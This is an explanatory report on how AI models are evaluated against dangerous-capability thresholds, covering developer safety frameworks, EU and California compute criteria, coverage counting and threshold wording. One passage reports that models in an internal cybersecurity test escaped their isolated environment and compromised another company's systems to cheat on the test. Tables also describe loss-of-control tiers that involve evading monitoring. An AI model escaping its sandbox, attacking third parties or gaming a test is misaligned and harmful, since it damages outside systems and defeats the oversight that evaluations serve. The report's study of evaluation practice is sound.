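# Tracking which AI models have been tested for dangerous capabilities

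## What does it mean for an AI model to be evaluated against a threshold?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a water supply. The companies that develop large AI models run such tests themselves, usually before release, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. Developers then compare the results with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous capability they set in advance. They can release a model below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but they have promised extra protection against theft and misuse for any model at or above it.

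In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed that developers publish safety frameworks, in which they set thresholds and commit to what they will do when a model crosses one. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised to write a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds.

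Test results are hard to track in practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI tests of every kind, found results scattered across leaderboards, company blogs, research papers and system cards (the documents that developers publish with a model), in inconsistent formats. Anyone tracking which models have been tested must first decide what counts as a model, a test and a result.

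### The model and the product around it

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as text, code or images. A system is the product that a developer builds on one or more models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, uses OpenAI's products as an example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

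It matters whether a test covers the bare model or the whole product, because the product may include a filter that blocks a question about pathogens which the model could answer. Testing the product measures what an ordinary user gets, while testing the bare model comes closer to measuring what a determined user gets after finding a way round the filter. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, everyone gets the bare model. Older documentation formats blur the two. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) points out that one of them, FactSheets, describes a whole AI service and so mixes evidence about the model with properties of the service around it.

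A model's capability, meaning what it can do under given conditions, is also distinct from its residual risk, which is the danger that remains once filters, monitoring and access controls are in place. Bengio and colleagues write that safety frameworks commonly call for a capability test before safeguards are applied, then an analysis of the remaining risk. A developer can therefore judge a highly capable model safe enough to sell.

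If a developer publishes only the scores of the safeguarded version, the model looks weaker than it will be once someone defeats the safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that developers test both versions. It also notes that the version without safeguards sometimes scores lower, possibly because the extra training that stops a model from refusing also damages its performance. Testing without safeguards therefore does not guarantee that the results show the model at its most capable.

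A model can be dangerous while being obedient, as when it helps a poisoner exactly as asked. For that reason, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, treats danger and disobedience as separate questions. A single incident can still involve both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat on the test.

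### From threat scenario to safeguard

A threshold is the middle of a chain that begins with a threat scenario, a description of how harm might come about. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example that shows most of the chain. In their scenario, a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. The developer assumes that the need for specialised laboratory technique holds such people back.

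The developer derives its threshold from this scenario. One real threshold, from Anthropic, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy such weapons. A computer cannot score a model against that wording directly, so the developer needs a stand-in. In the invented example, it is a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Human novices score 60%. Before the test, the developer registers with an outside party how it will interpret the result. It will treat a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, and a score of 60% or more as some evidence that the model has it and a reason for further tests.

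Evaluators deliberately give a failing score much more weight than a passing one, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than guiding real laboratory work. But a failing score is strong evidence only if the testers tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts. If it was weak, a low score may reflect the testers' work more than the model's limits.

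Next comes the determination, the formal statement, usually by the developer, that the model is below, at or above the threshold. It rests on judgement as well as scores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large developers that belong to this industry body, separates the evaluation, a structured test, from the assessment, which combines several tests with expert analysis. It describes three common approaches:

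- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that has already gone through evaluation. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer judged safe to release, the developer may stop there.
- A bottleneck assessment checks for the particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and success, such as coaching a novice through laboratory work.
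- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of the harmful task in a safe imitation, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference.

If the model reaches the threshold, the developer is committed to adding safeguards by tightening security, restricting access or monitoring use. Bengio and colleagues call this arrangement an if-then commitment.

The weakest step in evaluating a model against a threshold is deciding whether a test result means the model has crossed it. CSIS describes an attacker who already has some of what an attack requires, such as money, training and equipment. Whether the model makes the harm feasible depends on how much of the rest it supplies, compared with the tools the attacker already had. Two biology studies that CSIS cites had very different results. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable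 protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage task. A developer might therefore have announced that its model had crossed the threshold if it had run only the writing test, or that it had not if it had run only the laboratory trial. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show that the stronger models that followed are below the threshold.

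### Four things "evaluated" can mean

In the weakest sense, "evaluated" means only that somebody tested the model in private. The developer knows the result, and perhaps a government institute does too, but outsiders have at most an assurance that the testing took place.

It can also mean that a result is public. A system card might give a score of 54% on a virology test and conclude that the model is below the threshold. Readers still can't judge that result without details such as whether the tested version is the one on sale and whether the score came from one attempt or fifty.

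In a fuller sense, a model has been evaluated against a threshold when the developer has published the method in enough detail for an outsider to judge it. McCaslin and colleagues list 28 criteria for this, including the number of questions, how answers were graded, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the human comparison group, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out. Some of these details are dangerous to publish, so they propose that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the published document. Their standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet it in full by candidly describing a bad test of a dangerous model.

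In the most demanding sense, a model has been evaluated against a threshold only if someone else has repeated the test. Even a fully disclosed test may not be repeatable, because it may have used a private version of the model or private questions. Repetition is rare across AI testing. Reuel and colleagues gathered about 102,000 reported results on 5,816 models and found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than the study's 5% tolerance. Most of these benchmarks measure ordinary skills, and independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks, so the figures do not carry over directly to weapons or hacking tests, but they do show that a single published score is limited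 evidence.

A model doesn't have to meet these meanings in order. An outside group can test a model whose developer has published nothing, and a government can test one thoroughly and keep the findings secret. A claim that a model "has been evaluated" is nearly useless unless the speaker specifies which meaning they intend.

### The possible outcomes, and one entry in the record

For each model and each risk area, the outcome falls under one of five heads.

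- Not tested: nobody ran an evaluation for this risk.
- Ruled out: the evidence convinced the evaluators that the model is below the threshold.
- Not ruled out: the evidence left the question open.
- Precautionary designation: the developer treats the model as over the threshold because tests could not rule it out.
- Reached: the developer or another evaluator concludes that the model has the capability.

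People often confuse "not ruled out", which describes the evidence, with a precautionary designation, which is a decision about how to act on that evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Calling those models "over the threshold" without qualification overstates what the tests found, but calling them "below the threshold" is a worse error.

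"Not tested" is the hardest outcome for an outsider to establish. If a search finds no system card and no outside study, a careful record-keeper writes "no published evaluation found" rather than "not tested", because the model may have been tested without the results being published.

McCaslin and colleagues use an imaginary model, Apex 2.7, to show how a developer should identify what it tested. An entry for it might look like the one below, whose other details are also imaginary.

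| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Apex 2.7-pre, a near-final version |
| Release date | 20 January 2025 (as Apex 2.7-post) |
| Risk area | Biological weapons |
| Threshold and framework version | Significant help to novices; developer's safety framework, version 2 |
| Who tested | The developer, with questions from an outside biosecurity group |
| Safeguards during the test | Off |
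| Date of the test | November 2024 |
| Outcome | Not ruled out (score 68%, rule-out line 60%); precautionary designation in January 2025 |
| Source | System card, 20 January 2025 |

Each field guards against a particular mistake. The exact version is there because one model can be listed under several names. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which a careless reader would count as three models. In the Apex entry, the tested version also differs slightly from the released one, and a reader would want the developer's estimate of the difference. The framework version matters because all twelve developers in METR's comparison provide for revising their policies, and a model that is "below the threshold" under version 2 may not be under version 3. The source lets a reader check whether the record-keeper copied the outcome or inferred it.

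### What coverage counts

Coverage is the share of models that ought to have an evaluation for which one is on record:

coverage = models with an evaluation on record ÷ models that ought to have one

To calculate the share of models that have been evaluated, a counter needs the number evaluated and the total number of models. The first depends on which sense of "evaluated" the counter accepts. The second is at least as hard to settle. Suppose a developer releases a model family in small, medium and large sizes. Six months later it updates each size and withdraws the originals, making six releases in total. It tested only the original large model, and only for biological risk.

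| What counts as one unit | Units | Units with a test | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The family | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| The large model, each version | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Each size, in any version | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Each release | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Each release in each of three risk areas | 18 | 1 | 6% |
| Each version still on sale | 3 | 0 | 0% |

All six percentages are correct. A developer could advertise the first and a critic the last without either misstating a fact.

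Counting by family can be justified. If the small and medium originals scored consistently below the large one on biology benchmarks, and the developer had found the large one safe without special safeguards, a relative assessment would cover all three. Coverage by release would then rise to three in six. The argument is much weaker for the updates. Bengio and colleagues observe that capability gains increasingly come from work done after initial training, which is the kind of work that goes into an update. They also describe distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and keeps much of its skill. A new version under an old name may therefore be more capable than the tested one, and a small model may be more dangerous than its size suggests. Counting by release is the safer default, with a note wherever a developer relies on a comparison with an earlier model.

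### Who uses such a record

Regulators need a testing record to check whether developers have done what the law or their own frameworks require, so the record must include every release and the framework version used for each determination. A buyer cares about one product, in the version being sold and with its included safeguards. CSIS advises government agencies that buy advanced AI to require recurring evaluations, and a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially, which presupposes a written record of what the last test covered.

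Rival developers look for the method, because a detailed account of another company's test helps them improve their own and shows how close the leading models have come to a threshold. The public mostly wants to know, in plain words, whether a model reached the threshold and who decided that. Reuel and colleagues found the same difference when they interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Nearly all the technical evaluators brought up whether they could rerun a test, while every policy participant brought up who had reported the result. The researchers therefore built two views of the same data, one with the settings of each test and one with a plain-language summary.

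## Which models are supposed to be evaluated?

Laws in the European Union and California set criteria for which models should be evaluated for dangerous capabilities. Each developer applies the criteria to its own models, and no single list covers them all. Both laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Rule | What brings a model in | Assessment of severe risks due? |
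|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP, and it generates language, or images or video from text | No |
| EU: model with systemic risk, by presumption | Over 10^25 FLOP | Yes, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| EU: model with systemic risk, by designation | A Commission decision, with no minimum compute | Yes |
| California: frontier model, smaller developer | Over 10^26 operations | No |
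| California: frontier model, large developer | Over 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, under the developer's own framework |

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the Act as it stood in July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act uses compute as a stand-in for capability, and presumes that a model has these capabilities when the cumulative computation "used for its training measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25" (ten trillion trillion).

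A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission of the model, which it must do within two weeks. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets it attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but they set out how the Commission will decide. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. The provider can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as a reason to remove the model from the class. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the model leaves the class, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

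The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. As the leading models improve, providers should therefore find it easier to rebut the presumption for a model slightly over 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must weigh the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. *Annex XIII*, a copy published by the compliance firm Prighter, lists criteria including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute used for training (or its cost, time or energy), and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111, published alongside the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, adds the number of business and end users and the model's level of autonomy.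 A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

### Working out a model's compute

For many language models, a developer or an outsider can estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 comes from adding the operations needed per parameter for each training token, which are about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

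The formula assumes that every parameter works on every token. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, and for these the usual practice is to count the active ones. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports that its DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and that it trained the model on 33 trillion tokens. So:

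6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| A model of V4-Pro's size at the EU line | 49 billion | 34 trillion | 10^25 |
| A model of V4-Pro's size at the California line | 49 billion | 340 trillion | 10^26 |

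By this estimate V4-Pro is 3% under the EU line, but the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first phase on general text. DeepSeek then trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and used distillation to train a single model to imitate them. If more than about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of this later training counts toward the line, V4-Pro would be over it.

Under the European Commission's rules, a provider generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, even data it later discarded. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of "parent" models used in distillation. DeepSeek could therefore probably leave out the training of its specialist models, but not the training of the final model on their outputs.

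Providers' estimates may also be off by up to 30%. A reported figure of 9.7 × 10^24 would be acceptable if the true one were anywhere from about 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, so an outsider can't tell from DeepSeek's paper whether V4-Pro is above the threshold. A developer that knows its hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

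### When someone else modifies the model

When another company trains an open-weight model further, it isn't obvious who must evaluate the result. The Commission considers that company the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the further training used more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified one is too.

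For a model of V4-Pro's size, a third of the original training compute is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 11 trillion more tokens of training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. It reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify.

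This rule probably misses the modification that matters most for misuse. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to stop it refusing dangerous requests needs far less than a third of the original compute, so they would not normally become a provider. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat them as one, but it would have to argue that the change significantly altered the systemic risk.

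The Commission applies a different rule to a provider's own updates. It treats everything the provider builds on one large pre-training run as the same model, however many versions are released. There will therefore be far fewer models in the EU's legal sense than releases, though the provider must keep assessing the risks.

### California's two tests

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as one trained using "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Comparable laws in other states use the same threshold.

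The second test is the company's revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the two tests together are meant to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models while sparing smaller companies.

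Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opposition, and excluded models below the compute threshold in the same round of changes, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had no such revenue test. According to another Assembly analysis, it covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

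SB 53 leaves a gap for new companies. A well-funded start-up could train a model using 10^26 operations before it had sold anything, and would have to publish only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for testing, and has little to do with how dangerous its model is. The legislature acknowledges in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

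### How many models are over the lines

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has the most detailed public count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In June 2025 it reported over 30, and its list names 33 from 12 developers. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above the threshold, but thought they were more likely below it.

Many of the 33 entries are educated guesses. Epoch rates nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer had published the sizes of a model and its training data, Epoch could calculate the compute. For many closed models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, using models with known compute as a guide. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, the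 method gave 1.5 × 10^25 instead of the true 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly putting it above the EU threshold.

Press accounts in 2026 gave a very different number. In April, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch. Epoch calls a model notable if it is highly cited, expensive to train, widely used, state of the art or historically significant. Its list of 33 includes any publicly disclosed model, notable or not, that Epoch found among the releases of leading laboratories, on leaderboards or among popular downloads. The list also covers video generators and Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

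The filter doesn't fully explain the difference, since most of the 33 are well-known models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twelve is also the number of developers on Epoch's list, so the article's figure may be a count of developers rather than models, though nothing in the article confirms this. A month later the same website published Tech Jacks Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026), which gives a count above 30. Epoch had already counted that many a year earlier, so the reported doubling is almost certainly not real growth. Epoch's list is the better source, but it is old, and the true number is now probably much higher.

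Epoch's list contains no model from 2026, and there seem to be no public compute estimates for the closed frontier models released that year. Epoch AI's data explorer shows only models for which it has some figure to plot, such as compute, parameters or dataset size, so a model whose developer discloses nothing can be missing from it. Given the trend, the closed 2026 models are very likely above 10^25 FLOP. It is harder to tell from outside whether they exceed 10^26, the threshold in California's law.

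Even the older models have caused confusion about the California threshold. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that no current model met it and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch's estimates contradict this. Epoch puts Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26, with high precision, and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, more than half the threshold.

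Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range from roughly 10 to 80 depending on investment and how many companies compete. Its central projection rises to 235 by 2030. Epoch counts training runs here, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, are one model.

### Whether compute is a good test

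Some critics of the EU threshold say it catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the threshold reflects technology from 2023 and that tens more models would soon pass it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). The independent experts who helped draft the risk sections of the EU's code of practice had also pushed for a higher one, according to *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (MLex, 2025).

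The other complaint is that the line misses capable models. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Three developments support this:

- Reasoning at run time. A model can improve its answers by working through a problem at length, and none of that computation counts as training. Epoch did not try to infer the compute of reasoning models such as o1 from their scores, because run-time computation may change the relationship between the two.
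- Distillation. The EU's count for a small model leaves out the training of the large one it learned from.
- Efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, so a fixed line represents more capability each year.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash illustrates the gap. By the formula above, it used about a quarter of the compute at the EU threshold and about an eighth of what Epoch estimates for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Yet DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, when given a larger reasoning budget, performs about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. These results come from DeepSeek's own tests, and the company says V4-Flash is weaker on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. Weaker knowledge might make the model less useful to someone making a weapon, but only testing can show whether it does.

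Raising the compute threshold would address the first complaint but make the second worse. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year in February 2026, but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria. In April it had still not committed to a change, and the July 2026 text keeps the threshold at 10^25.

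The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before the model exists. They have to plan their chips and data in advance, so they can know months ahead whether an evaluation will be due. The Commission expects providers to make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable measure for now, partly because compute is a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. Epoch also defends compute as a useful proxy, because models trained with more of it tend to score higher on benchmarks.

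Compute doesn't need to measure danger precisely to be useful for deciding who has to test. If the threshold includes a harmless model, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. Missing a dangerous one is much worse, and designation is supposed to guard against that. But the Commission can hardly designate a model for its capabilities until someone has tested them, and the threshold exists to make that testing happen. The Commission could start from other Annex XIII criteria, such as the number of users, but those are weak evidence of whether a model can help with a weapon.

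### Screening by capability instead

The alternative is to run a cheap test on every model and require a full evaluation only of those that do well. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders. A developer that adopts it can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk, without a full evaluation, if three things are true:

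- The model scores below a general capability threshold, on common benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. METR suggests setting it below the best models of early 2024.
- The model scores below a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

To avoid a full evaluation, a model must stay below the line on every benchmark. METR leaves developers to set the lines but supplies reference scores. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. If a developer set its line for that test at 45%, a model that scored 50% would need a full evaluation even if it stayed below the line on every other benchmark.

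In METR's scheme, a model's abilities, not its compute, trigger the first full evaluation. After that, the developer repeats the evaluation for any model with at least four times more effective compute (compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) than the last one it evaluated. It also repeats the evaluation at least every six months, to catch improvements made after training.

The template and the EU's presumption give opposite answers for V4-Flash. Judged by compute alone, the model is well outside the EU's systemic-risk class. But it rivals GPT-5.2 at reasoning, so it would almost certainly exceed a capability line based on early 2024, and the template would then require its developer to do a full evaluation. The capability screen is the better test for efficient models like this one.

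Screening models with simple benchmarks also has weaknesses. The template is voluntary, and a developer can fill in the blanks in its own favor. METR describes simple benchmarks as only an approximate proxy for dangerous skills, so it wants the thresholds set low. Screening also can't begin until there is a model to test, whereas a compute estimate is available before training starts.

METR's choice of a fixed date matters because, if "behind the frontier" meant behind the current best model, a developer that stayed six months behind would always be excused, however dangerous its models became. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities has this flaw, because it is relative to the most advanced models of the day. A model could leave the systemic-risk class simply because its rivals had improved, even though it was still just as useful to an attacker.

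## What result counts as crossing a threshold?

Most developers define their capability thresholds in words, by describing what a model could help someone do. Whether a model has crossed one therefore depends on the wording, which differs between companies, and on how much a test score can prove.

### How developers word their thresholds

METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve developers' frameworks quotes the wording in use at the time. The most common dangers in the frameworks are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which could speed up the development of even more capable models. The table below gives the wording that five of the twelve developers use for biology and chemistry, where it is easiest to compare.

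| Risk area | Developer | What crosses the threshold, or what the framework covers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | CBRN-3: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy a weapon. CBRN-4: it can substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. |
| Biological and chemical weapons | OpenAI | High: it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis without human help. |
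| Biological and chemical weapons | Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Meta | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, such as a small group with low or moderate skill carrying out complex laboratory work. |
| Biological and chemical weapons | xAI | Numerical thresholds for malicious use, a category that includes these weapons. |
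| Cyberattack | All five | All five frameworks cover it. |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | These three frameworks cover it. |
| Manipulation of people | Google DeepMind | Only this framework covers it. |
| Loss of control | Google DeepMind, xAI | Google DeepMind calls the category misalignment. |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, and sets each level at the minimum capability a model would need to do so. xAI's thresholds look the most precise because they are numbers, but xAI writes in its framework only that it "may utilize" them, which is a weak commitment.

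All of this wording is from 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the frameworks with the EU's code of practice, dates the five versions between April and September. Anthropic has since replaced its version and now calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Anyone reading a determination from 2026 should look up the version it refers to before relying on the table.

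The developers' thresholds are most alike where they concern non-experts in biology. Anthropic and OpenAI both set a threshold at serious help to someone with a basic technical background. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with only introductory experience of biology, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, describes a non-expert who can make a viable pandemic agent with the model's help. All four companies worry that a model could make up for the lack of training that has so far kept most people from making biological weapons.

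Their wording still differs enough to change a result. Anthropic's CBRN-3 requires the model to help people make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, while OpenAI's High threshold requires only that it help create the threat. A model that could coach a novice through growing a pathogen, but could not help them spread it, would reach OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's.

The choice of baseline matters even more. OpenAI compares a model's help with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as AI improves. Suppose a developer instead compared each new model with the previous one, and each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points. The tenth model would add 20 points over the tools that existed before the series, which most people would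 call meaningful, but no model would cross the threshold because each added only two points over its predecessor.

### The same word for different dangers

Several developers grade danger with words such as "high" and "critical", but comparing these grades across companies can be misleading. The table shows why by applying the biology thresholds in OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks, as quoted by METR, to five hypothetical models.

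| What the model makes possible | OpenAI's grade | Microsoft's grade |
|---|---|---|
| An expert gets some help with a known threat | Below High | Medium |
| Someone with a science education makes a known threat | High | High |
| A low-skilled person makes a known threat | High | Critical |
| An expert makes a new threat that isn't highly dangerous | Below Critical | High |
| An expert makes a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical |

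The companies disagree most clearly about models that help low-skilled people. Microsoft gives its top grade to a model that significantly lowers the barriers for such people. OpenAI reserves its top grade, Critical, for new threats and for models that can do the work unaided, so a model that helped large numbers of untrained people make a known weapon would remain at High. OpenAI would still have to put strong safeguards in place before releasing that model, but it would not have to have them during development, as it would at Critical.

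Meta's high and moderate levels describe how much a model helps towards a threat scenario, and its critical level means that the model would uniquely enable someone to carry the scenario out. Meta has committed to stop development if it can't mitigate a critical risk. Its scenarios include small groups with low or moderate skill acquiring medium-impact weapons, so a model that OpenAI would call High could be critical at Meta. Google DeepMind and Amazon use "critical" in the name of every threshold, so the word doesn't indicate how severe one threshold is relative to another.

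A grade can also disappear when a company revises its framework. OpenAI rated two of its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, "medium" because they could help experts plan how to produce a known biological threat. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which contains the thresholds in the table, sets thresholds only at High and Critical. A model listed as "medium" and a later one listed as "below High" might therefore have the same ability.

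### OpenAI's second scheme

OpenAI now grades its models under two schemes, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. The newer document serves as OpenAI's published framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice. It applies to the models those laws cover, and coverage depends on a model's training compute. The Preparedness Framework has no compute test. The risks the newer framework addresses include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

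The newer scheme has risk tiers instead of High and Critical.

| Risk area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help equal to public resources, or material help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
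| CBRN | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis alone |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |
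| Harmful manipulation | None set | None set | None set |

For biology and chemistry, the two schemes have the same thresholds under different names, so a record-keeper can translate between them. The description of Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. Tier 1 matches neither Preparedness threshold and is closer to a starting point, so a model "at Tier 1" has not crossed a danger threshold in the usual sense.

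The translation is harder for loss of control. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI self-improvement, which is only one part of it, while the tiers also cover deception and acting without permission. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the self-improvement element, and warns that they may change substantially. The tiers also combine several abilities. A model could match an expert at long software projects but be poor at hiding from its monitors. It would then fit half of the Tier 2 description, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that counted as reaching the tier.

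OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation, which has led to a dispute over its legal duties. It argues that monitoring a model in use is a better defence against risks such as influence operations than testing the model before release. This argument has some merit, because an influence campaign depends on how many accounts are posting and who sees their posts, and a test of the model alone can't measure either. But Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation among its risks, and a developer without a threshold for it can't report that a model has crossed one.

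The label CBRN also covers more than the tests do. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and puts biology first because the possible harm is greater. It writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its CBRN thresholds below the level of a new "threat vector" mention only biological and chemical threats. So when OpenAI determines that a model is below a CBRN tier, that is mainly a finding about biology and chemistry.

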